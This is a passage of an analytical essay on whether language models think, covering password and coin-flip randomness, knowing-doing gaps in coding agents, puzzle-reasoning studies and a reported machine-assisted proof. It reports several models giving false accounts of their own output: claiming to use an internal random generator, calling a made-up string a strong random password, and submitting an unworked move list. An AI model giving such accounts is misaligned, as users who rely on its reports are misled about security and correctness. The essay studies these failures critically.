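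This looks more like an ability that people already have but don't use when simply asked, although players also learn from losing. But competition does not remove the preferences people share. Falk and colleagues asked one group to hide three ships in a grid of 25 squares and another group to search for them. The hiders favored some of the same squares as the seekers, so the seekers found more ships than chance would predict.

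For aix1's stranger, the game results matter more than the training, because a person stopped in the street won't have practiced with statistical feedback. A stranger who expected an opponent to try to guess the password might make up a better one, so a fair test would tell both the stranger and the model about the opponent.

### Passwords people choose

Bonneau's *The science of guessing* studies real passwords from 69.3 million Yahoo accounts, collected over 48 hours in May 2011. To protect users, the software scrambled each password with a secret key, which was destroyed before the analysis. Bonneau could count how often each password occurred without seeing the passwords themselves.

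The most common password protected 1.08% of the accounts, which is a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. An online attacker, who types guesses into a login page, usually gets only a few tries per account. To measure resistance to this kind of attack, Bonneau used

bits = log2(guesses per account / share of accounts opened)

For ten guesses, the result was 9.1 bits, which implies that the ten most common passwords would open about 1.8% of accounts. An offline attacker has stolen a site's scrambled password file and can make unlimited guesses. Bonneau estimated that breaking into half the accounts offline would be about as hard as if users had picked their passwords at random from 3 million equally likely options, or 21.6 bits. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against online attacks and about 20 against offline ones.

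People appear to do much better than Claude, whose passwords had a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits, but Bonneau's figures pool millions of people, while Claude's come from one model answering the same request repeatedly. An attacker who knows a particular person's pets and birthdays may need far fewer guesses than the pooled figure suggests. The task was also different, because Yahoo's users had to remember their passwords and nobody had asked them for random ones.

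Bonneau found some evidence that people don't choose weak passwords only because they care little about their Yahoo accounts. Users who had stored a payment card chose the very weakest passwords less often, but their passwords held up no better than average against an offline attack. The strongest passwords came from people who had reset a forgotten password at least five times. Their estimated strength was 26.6 bits against an attacker trying to break into half of the accounts, far below the 98 bits of a truly random 16-character password. Bonneau concluded that there was still no compelling evidence that motivated people can choose passwords that withstand a capable attacker.

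A few people evidently use a generator. Among 32.6 million passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009, Bonneau found more than twenty that looked like random 128-bit strings, which hardly anyone would make up themselves. Others may have used shorter random passwords, which are harder to recognize. Aix1's stranger is from outside Silicon Valley, and so is probably less likely to use a generator.

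Asking people for random characters would match the models' task better. *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) warns that even a user who tries to pick each character at random gets no guaranteed level of security, because researchers don't understand the entropy of what people produce. The evidence is better for digits. In a 2008 study, 37 people dictated random digits for as long as they liked. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, gave GPT-3.5 a similar task 10,000 times:

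| Next digit | People | GPT-3.5 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 7.6% | 0.1% | 10% |
| One higher | 15.4% | 6.3% | 9% |
| One lower | 16.9% | 7.8% | 9% |

Harrison concludes that the model avoids repetition and counting more effectively than people do. Avoiding counting makes its output more random than theirs, but avoiding repetition makes it much less random. A truly random string of 16 digits has no immediate repeats about 21% of the time. At the rates in the table, a person's string would have none about 31% of the time, and GPT-3.5's about 98%. Claude shows a similar habit in its passwords, which never repeat a character.

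The human habits in the table make the digits only slightly more predictable. If people's sequences had no other patterns, each digit would still carry about 3.26 of the possible 3.32 bits. They do have other patterns, so the true figure is lower, but people can make up a sequence without making it almost completely predictable.

These studies support the stranger comparison's central claim, that people who can think often give guessable answers when they make them up. They justify using a high probability, in the password argument's odds formula, that a thinker working unaided will give a weak password. They provide much less evidence about a programmer with a laptop, and they don't make it likely that a thinker's answers would be as concentrated as Claude's.

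### Coin flips by people and models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg made the most direct comparison of models with people, taking the human results from earlier studies. They asked six models to "Flip a fair coin" or to "Flip 20 fair coins", at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. The models are old and include the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

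At a temperature of 1, the models chose heads this often:

| Source | Single flip | First of 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81% | 94% |
| People | no separate figure | about 80% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |

Van Koevering and Kleinberg say that models exaggerate the human preference for heads. That is true of the totals, but the human total again pools many people, so it doesn't show how predictable each person is.

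The order in which the instructions mention heads and tails affects people and models differently. In one human study, 87% of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did when they mentioned tails first. Qwen showed the opposite effect, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads came first and 91% when tails did. The other models showed no consistent pattern. The Qwen figures come from the highest temperature, at which about two thirds of its responses were unusable, but the results still suggest that the preference for heads has different causes in people and in models.

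Patterns within a sequence allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on pooling first answers from different people. People switch sides about 60% of the time. Even at higher temperatures, most of the models switched about five out of a possible seven times in eight flips, or 71% of the time. Llama 3 varied far less, beginning 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin would produce one time in 16.

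To measure predictability, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict each eighth flip from the seven before it. They scored the program by its average squared error. If an event has probability p and the program correctly predicts p, the expected error is

error = p(1 − p)

A fair coin scores 0.25, and lower scores mean that a sequence is easier to predict. The best programs score slightly above 0.24 on human sequences. Someone who knew only that people switch between heads and tails 60% of the time would score 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so that habit alone could account for nearly all the predictability that programs have found. The next flip in a human sequence is still hard to guess, despite this bias.

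Most of the models were easier to predict than people. In one set of results, Llama 3 scored 0.149, about what a program would get if it could predict each flip with 82% confidence. Llama 3.1 scored 0.248, so its flips were harder to predict than people's. GPT-3.5 came close to the human level at high temperatures.

The wording of the requests may have put the models at a disadvantage. A person told to flip a coin can take one out of a pocket, whereas the people in the earlier studies knew they had to imagine the flips. GPT models often reminded the user that they had no coin. Llama claimed at least once to be using a random number generator, and another time it reported a "bad flip (retrying)".

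Reading sequences that people made up does not seem to explain why models switch too often. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found no such sequences of ten or more flips in large samples of web pages and Wikipedia, and only 13 in a sample from a statistics forum. In the strings of Hs and Ts they found elsewhere, mostly in computer code, another H followed an H at least 62% of the time, the opposite of what the models do. The models also switched too often when asked to assign patients to a treatment or a control group, with no mention of coins.

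The bias therefore probably doesn't come from copying examples of coin flips. But the researchers searched samples of public text, which didn't include the examples developers used in post-training. Models may also have learned from ordinary descriptions of chance that a random sequence should look well mixed, which is the mistake people make.

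## Whether models know that their own passwords are weak

The commenter plagiarist wrote that Claude had no way to "know" its answer would be wrong, because its training had not covered the case. The comparison with a stranger doesn't address this claim, since a stranger who gives a weak password may know that it is weak.

The claim could mean that Claude lacks the information that made-up passwords are easy to guess, or that it has this information but doesn't use it when a user asks for a password. It could also mean that Claude has the information but can't judge its own output, and so mistakes a predictable string for a random one. People can fail in all three ways, but the evidence about models is different for each.

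### Coding agents with a generator at hand

Irregular asked several coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for passwords. One short command, `openssl rand`, is enough to get output from a secure generator. Some agents used it and others made up a password:

| Agent and model | Asked to "generate" a password | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Usually made one up, sometimes ran `openssl rand` | Wrote that the request was simple and needed no tools |
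| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually ran a generator | Made one up when asked to "suggest" a password |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Made one up in some runs | Planned to work "locally, without external tools" |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes ran a generator, several times made one up | Called its own string a "strong random password" |
| Gemini CLI, mostly Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran a generator | Made one up when asked to "suggest" a password |

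Irregular doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so "usually" could mean 60% of runs or 90%. But Opus 4.5 sometimes ran the right command, so a lack of information can't explain why it usually didn't. In its written explanation, it misjudged what the task required, while GPT-5.3-Codex misjudged the quality of its own string. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex planned to check with the user first, but asked only about the length and types of characters, not about how to generate the password.

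Another result suggests that the model lacked some information. Gemini 3 Pro, tested without a coding agent, warned the user not to use the password it had just written, because the password had been "processed through servers". That is a real risk, but it is separate from the password being easy to guess. The model had probably learned general advice about sending secrets over the internet, but not much about passwords written by chatbots.

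Two of the agents switched methods when the request used "suggest" instead of "generate". This is less damning if users mean different things by the two words. People asked for a suggestion will often say whatever comes to mind, and a user who asks for a suggested password might only want an idea to work from. But many users would copy the result, so an agent that considered this would have a reason to run the generator for both requests.

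The switch shows that the agents' choice of method depends on wording. It doesn't show that they lack the relevant knowledge, since the same model with the same tools used a generator when asked to "generate" a password. Perhaps "generate" often appears near `openssl rand` in the training text and "suggest" does not. A researcher could test this by changing only the wording, for example from "make me a password" to "I need a new password", and then changing only the purpose, from a bank account to a character in a novel. An agent that had grasped why randomness matters would switch methods only when the purpose changed.

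Similar differences appeared in ordinary programming work, where the user may never mention a password. When asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server" (a kind of database), agents often generated the password properly. Some agents made one up when the user asked for a MariaDB server and then for a root user, the account with full control over it. In a setup script for another database, an agent wrote the password `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`. Although the word "secure" adds something to the request, a root account needs a strong password either way.

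### Stating the odds and missing them

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a study from Google DeepMind, gave Gemini models the job of a security guard. On each request, the model chose one of four servers to inspect. An attacker who had studied the model's habits would attack the server it inspected least often, and would succeed unless the model happened to inspect that server. The attacker's chance of success is

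success = 1 − min_i p_i

Here p_i is the share of requests in which the model inspects server i. The guard does best by inspecting each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3 Flash's choices would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of requests and server B in almost all the rest, so it almost never inspected A or D.

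Gu and colleagues write that strong models can identify the even strategy as the best one. But they told the models to choose each server with equal probability, so this experiment tests only whether the models can carry out a strategy they were given. The reasoning the models wrote on simpler tasks is better evidence of what they know. When asked for a random digit, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly wrote that each of the ten had a probability of 1/10. It then wrote that it would use its "internal pseudo-random number generator", reported that the generator had produced a 3, and answered 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked 7 and wrote: "There's no bias; the choice is random enough for this operation."

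Both models were right about what an even choice is but wrong about themselves, because a network has no random generator it can use to pick a digit fairly. Of the three readings of plagiarist's claim, the one that fits these cases best is that models can't judge their own output.

The mistake is partly excusable, because choosing server C once is not an error. The bias appears only over many requests, and a model in a fresh chat has no record of the others. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the last digit it had chosen, it mostly moved back and forth between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. When they showed it all the digits it had chosen so far, its choices became reasonably even, although it tended to jump away from its last digit.

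Models also do well when someone else supplies the randomness. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B the random number 0.6394 and asked it to choose evenly among seven colors. It multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get about 4.48, rounded down to 4 and chose purple, the color in position 4 when counting from 0. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed a statistical test when they converted such numbers into digits. When the models had to make up the starting number themselves, their output was biased again.

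Access to Python didn't completely solve the problem. The Gemini models wrote sensible code, but the test system started the random number generator in the same state each time, so the results still weren't random. The researchers had to tell the models to seed the generator, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this reliably, but Gemini 2.5 did not.

Even a seed from the clock would be a poor choice for a password. A minute contains 60 million microseconds, so an attacker who knew to the nearest minute when the program ran would need to try at most 60 million seeds, or about 26 bits. A secure generator uses unpredictable data that the operating system collects. A model may therefore know that it should run code to generate a password but not know which code is safe.

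Models also make false claims of randomness when choosing between people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach math, with no other information. They searched the answers for words suggesting a random choice, and checked whether the choice changed when they swapped the order of the options. Someone choosing at random would favor the same gender in both orders in half of the pairs. In one set of questions about who should receive some advantage, Llama-3.1-70B did so in 90%.

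Some models chose more evenly when told to answer randomly. Given pairs of sentences, one matching a gender stereotype and one reversing it, Llama-3.1-70B normally chose one kind 61 percentage points more often than the other, and the instruction reduced this gap only to 59. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the gap fell from 65 points to 3. Marcuzzi and colleagues treat a gap of zero as random behavior, but a model that always picked the first option would also average zero once the researchers had swapped the order. The newer models may therefore have become more random, or they may only have favored one kind of sentence less.

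### People who know better

Matthias Urlichs commented on Schneier's post that humans do this too, referring to people who have the information but don't use it. He gave "$ekriT1248" as an example of what they type when they are busy. He thought the model's problem was similar, because it can explain how to generate a password "if you ask it". He proposed giving models a suitable tool and then training them to use it.

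Research on people partly supports this picture. Hanamsagar (2016), in *How users choose and reuse passwords*, collected participants' existing passwords in a lab and interviewed them about their habits. Their passwords for important sites were only one or two characters longer than the others and about ten times as strong, a gain of only log2 10, or 3.3 bits. Hanamsagar names fatigue with security demands as one of the main causes of weak passwords, which is consistent with people knowing that their passwords are weak. But 84% of participants reused passwords between important and unimportant sites, and one of the main causes was that they misunderstood the risk.

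People also misjudge particular passwords. Tkacik's *Password Perceptions Don't Always Match Reality* describes a 2016 study by Blase Ur and colleagues in which participants expected `ieatkale88` to be about as secure as `iloveyou88`. One participant explained that both were dictionary words followed by numbers. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need four billion times as many guesses for `ieatkale88`, a difference of about 32 bits, because "iloveyou" is one of the most common strings in passwords.

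The participant described both strings correctly but didn't take into account how many other people choose "iloveyou". KeePass rated the password Claude generates most often at about 100 bits for much the same reason. A model in a single chat can't see how often its other chats return the same string, just as a user can't see what strangers type. Unlike the user, though, the model is wrong about its own habits.

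People can judge the strength of some passwords fairly well. In *PASDJO*, Seitz and Hussmann (2017) studied players of an online password-rating game. The players' ratings were fairly close to the researchers' estimates, except that they underrated passphrases (passwords made of several words) by 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Many people who choose a weak password could therefore probably recognize it as weak if asked.

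### Measuring the gap between knowing and doing

Researchers call a system's failure to act on something it can correctly state a knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured one in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model had 50 turns to press colored buttons that paid different amounts on average, and had to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others. A standard method gives each button a score, which in a common version is

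score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of turns so far and n is how many times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. After 12 turns, a button pressed ten times with an average payout of 0.5 scores about 1.2. A button pressed twice with an average of 0.3 scores about 1.9, so the player should press it again despite its lower average.

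The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still pressed that button in only 21% of cases. It mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, in 58% of cases by one of the paper's figures and 64% by another.

As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, other software can get around the problem by running the method that the model has written. This is what happened when jonas21 added "using Python". But an agent that already has such software must still decide to use it, and Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested that decision more directly. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks under two conditions. In one, the model could not do the task and only listed the tools it would need. In the other, it did the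 task however it liked. They scored each list, and each set of tools actually used, by its overlap with the tools the task required:

J = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

X is the set of tools the model listed or used, and T is the set it needed. If a task needs a calendar and a weather service and the model uses only the weather service, it scores 1/2. On tasks that required tools, the models' average scores ranged from 97% to 99% when they listed the tools, but from 56% to 97% when they did the task. The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning listed the right tools but failed to use them correctly in 44% of these tasks. The reasoning version did so in 4%, though GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did in 21%.

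Models also used tools they had said they didn't need. On tasks that required no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning recognized this but used one anyway in 42% of cases. So a preference for answering without help doesn't fully explain the gap.

One weakness of this comparison is that asking a model to list the necessary tools makes it consider whether it needs any, which an ordinary request doesn't. The high scores show only what models can state when prompted, which is all Urlichs claimed. Similarly, a person who is asked whether a typed password is a good idea may give an answer that wouldn't have occurred to them while filling in a form.

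Researchers have also looked for unused knowledge inside a network. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by doctors, some of which described a hazard. A simple probe of the model's internal numbers ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, yet the model's answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference, 53 percentage points, as a gap, but the first figure measures how well the probe ranks cases and the second measures how many hazards the model identified. A cautious referee could rank fouls perfectly by seriousness and still call only half of them. As the experiments on rhymes showed, a probe can also find information that the network hardly uses. The result shows that the network contained information about hazards, but not that the model could have acted on it.

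### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model can also show some knowledge of its own limits by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge by a benchmarking firm, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. If the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the firm's description of the scale, then

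guess rate = wrong / (100 − correct) = (correct − index) / (100 − correct)

The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right. In late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an index of only 46. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, for a guess rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54, but was not among the top three for accuracy, where the third-highest score was 66%. It therefore got at most 66% right and at most 12% wrong, for a guess rate of at most about 35%. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but it was right on at least about 85% of those it attempted, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

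Carbon seems to be fairly good at telling which facts it doesn't know. Concluding that Fable 5.1 is bad at this would be less secure, because a model may guess even when it has signs that it is unsure. Students do the same on exams that don't penalize wrong answers, and training may have rewarded some models for always attempting an answer.

This ability may not help much with passwords. A very high probability for one answer to a factual question is often a reason to trust that answer, but a password character with a very high probability is easy to guess. GPT-5.2 gave one character in its password a probability of 99.7%, so a model that had learned to doubt only its uncertain outputs would not flag that character as a weakness.

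### Whether the gap counts against thought

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" suggests that a system with such a gap knows something. We wouldn't say that a broken smoke detector has one, because it doesn't know anything about fires. If so, critics who cite the gap as evidence that a model doesn't think have already conceded that it has knowledge.

But researchers usually establish that a model "knows" something only from what it can state or calculate. A skeptic can say that a model is like a talking toy that plays a recording of "Look both ways before you cross" and then rolls into the road. On this view, models learned to write security advice from security advice and passwords from sample passwords, and the two abilities are unconnected. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers shows that a model's explanations and its actions can come from separate processes.

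The toy's recording never affects where it rolls, but what models can state sometimes affects what they do. Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure generator, and Qwen3-32B worked out the right color from the number it was given. Another commenter on Schneier's post, Rob Russell, got 50 passwords from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that all began with a capital letter. After what he called a gentle scolding, Claude acknowledged the bias and produced a more varied set, then wrote a Python program that used a secure source. This is one user's report, and it doesn't show whether Claude would have rejected a mistaken criticism. But it is hard to explain if nothing connects a model's statements about passwords with the way it makes them.

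A gap that appears only sometimes is therefore weak evidence that models can't think, and better evidence that an agent didn't consider its method on a particular occasion. If small changes in wording repeatedly make the gap appear or disappear, that also strengthens Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that models behave too inconsistently to have beliefs.

A smaller gap isn't always a sign of better thinking, either. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, a model had the relevant knowledge but didn't turn it into a decision. The most cautious models had the largest gaps, often because they asked for more information when medical guidelines allowed several treatments. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small gap because it chose a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

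Plagiarist's claim that the model had no way to know is wrong about an agent like Opus 4.6, which ran a generator when the request used one verb but not when it used another. The claim is more accurate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote that its choice of 7 had no bias. But the participant who thought `iloveyou88` was as safe as `ieatkale88` also misjudged a password while thinking about it.

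## Whether a model's written steps are reasoning

A model has very little to work out when asked for a password. Puzzles take more work, so they are a natural test for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that these models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough, and some critics took this as proof that the written steps only look like reasoning.

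### Puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles because models may already have seen the answers to published math problems. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of a US math competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better, which suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data. With a puzzle, researchers can also raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

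The best known of the four puzzles is Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

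The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better while writing less. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning versions did better. Past a certain size, both scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Marcus points out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that it got less than 80% right with seven disks and almost none with eight.

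Other results seemed even more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models collapsed, the models wrote fewer thinking steps, although they had plenty of room left. Telling them the solution method hardly helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a way that carries over to harder cases.

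### Long answers and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply, credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But its objection to River Crossing is correct. If the boat holds k people, the puzzle has a solution only when k is at least 4 or when there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs were impossible. They have since dropped those sizes, and they reply that most models were already failing at three pairs.

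Lawsen also argued that the longest answers would not fit in the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun of Tower of Hanoi in which no answer ran out of space, so the limit itself was not the main problem.

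A model might still stop early because it predicts that the answer will be too long. Lawrence Chan, in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), repeated part of the experiment and read what the models wrote. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would explain why the thinking steps got shorter. Chan sees it as a sign of good judgment, which seems only half right. It was sensible to point out that the list was too long, but a careful person would not then hand in a made-up one. The behavior began at nine disks, so it doesn't explain the failures at eight.

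Small slips could explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, then

P(no mistakes) = a^(2^n − 1)

With a = 0.99, the chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The model in this example is equally reliable at every move and fails on larger puzzles only because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But Claude's accuracy fell more sharply. If independent slips had reduced it to 80% at seven disks, it should have been about 64% at eight. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, much earlier than the end of a seven-disk solution. Something besides length must have made the larger puzzle harder.

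The random draw of tokens does not explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that DeepSeek-R1 always produced its most likely token, the model failed at eight disks. With the usual random draws, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that the slips are related. At each step of a repetitive task, the network should use only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors build up over a long text until a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q, which reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2, it becomes

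accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

Here c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model looks almost perfect on short tasks and does much worse on longer ones, without any change in its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a simple rule for finding which disk to move next. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve, and they conclude that the cause was a buildup of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The fit is only modest evidence for this, because other explanations also predict a falling curve and the formula has two adjustable numbers. In a better test, the model labeled every digit in a multiplication with its place, which should make the right digits easier to find. With these labels,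 Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and changed only how many moves they asked for, so their experiment can't explain why mistakes came earlier when Shojaee and colleagues added a disk.

### People and eight disks

Marcus admits that many people also fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Chan says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and would write a program instead. A commenter quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a roundup of reactions, says that a person given a few hours would fail at the largest puzzles.

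This reply has the same logical form as the stranger comparison. A critic might argue that models can't reason because they make errors, and anything that can reason would follow a known method without error, however long it takes. One careful person who loses track at move 200 disproves the claim that reasoning rules out such errors. As with passwords, this doesn't show that the model was reasoning.

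Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that the Apple study does not depend on that premise. The researchers objected that the models' written thoughts did not show a logical process, and that the models failed even when they only had to follow given steps. Pointing out that people also make mistakes doesn't directly answer this objection. But the researchers tested no people, so they can't show that a person's written steps would look more logical under the same conditions. Chan suggests that explaining the method didn't help because the models already knew it and had trouble only carrying it out. That might also be true of people.

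The human evidence is much weaker here than for passwords. Bonneau had data from 69.3 million accounts, while Chan was guessing about himself. The conditions also matter, because someone playing with real disks can always see where the disks are. At two seconds a move, 255 moves take less than nine minutes, and Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game. Writing out all 255 moves in a fixed format, with no disks to look at, is a different task and closer to what the models had to do. A fair test would give people only text and the same instructions the models had, then compare how often people and models fail, where they first go wrong and whether they detect their mistakes.

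Marcus also objects, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, that people build computers to avoid human errors, so we should expect a machine to do better than people. This is a reasonable demand if the machine is going to run a power plant. But it doesn't help decide whether the machine thinks, since a pocket calculator is more reliable than a person at long division and hardly anyone concludes that it thinks better.

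A model can meet this demand if it is allowed to write code. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they were usually right, though there were too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare using one to a student using software on a calculus exam. Their first objection is plausible, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But a model might also fail to write out the moves because small errors accumulate, so neither result is a good test of reasoning.

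### Later attempts at the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often repeating legal moves back and forth without reaching a solution. These results count against the idea that the models failed only because they had to write one long answer.

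The model did much better on River Crossing once every puzzle had a solution. It could solve the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, and also with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The second result is less impressive than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same procedure for 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and it has to search for one.

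Other researchers greatly reduced the slips by dividing up the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The method asks the model for each move separately, repeats the request, and chooses the move by a vote among the answers. The result shows that models can be extremely reliable at single steps, but not that they can keep track of a long plan, because other software carried the position from one request to the next.

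Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the method for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models got most moves right almost every time, but on the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different positions, so the puzzle alone did not determine which moves were hard.

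Pushkin and Abbé then had the models write out eight moves ahead whenever repeated answers disagreed, and combined overlapping attempts. This way, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, which take 195 moves, in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 of each color, which take 323 moves, in 80%. Looking ahead made the hardest moves more accurate, perhaps because a bad move leads to trouble that the model can detect a few lines later. Writing out the later moves seems to have improved the choice of the first one here.

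Chan found better evidence of memorized answers. Models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he used the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of describing it with actors and agents. Claude's written steps sometimes never reached a solution, but its final answer was correct. Chan thinks the answer came from its training data. A test of reasoning should therefore use problems with no published answers.

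### Answers that nobody had written down

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was such a problem until recently. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also ran computer checks that confirmed both the original 17-million-line proof and a later 76,000-line version, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

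This result rules out the simplest skeptical explanation, that Claude was recalling a stored answer. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years without finding one, so the training data contained none to copy. Blind guessing can't explain the result either. Even if there were only two possible lines at each point in the shorter version, there would be 2^76,000 candidate proofs. Lean rejects invalid steps at once, but it doesn't show whether a valid step leads any closer to the Riemann hypothesis, so something else had to pick out the useful steps from a vast number of valid ones.

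A skeptic can still say that Claude combined methods from its training data. It probably did, but human mathematicians also combine methods they learned from other people. The skeptic would have to explain why combining old methods to prove something new isn't reasoning when a program does it. Searle could answer, since he thought that even perfect results don't show understanding. Someone who claims only that models can't work out anything new would find it much harder to answer.

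We can't tell from the proof what kind of process found it. A computer can check every line regardless of whether the idea came from a long chain of argument, thousands of failed attempts or a person's suggestion. Alpöge had a large part in the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. It is hard to divide the credit from that remark. But supervisors also guide their students, and we don't conclude that the students aren't thinking, only that some of the ideas may not be theirs.

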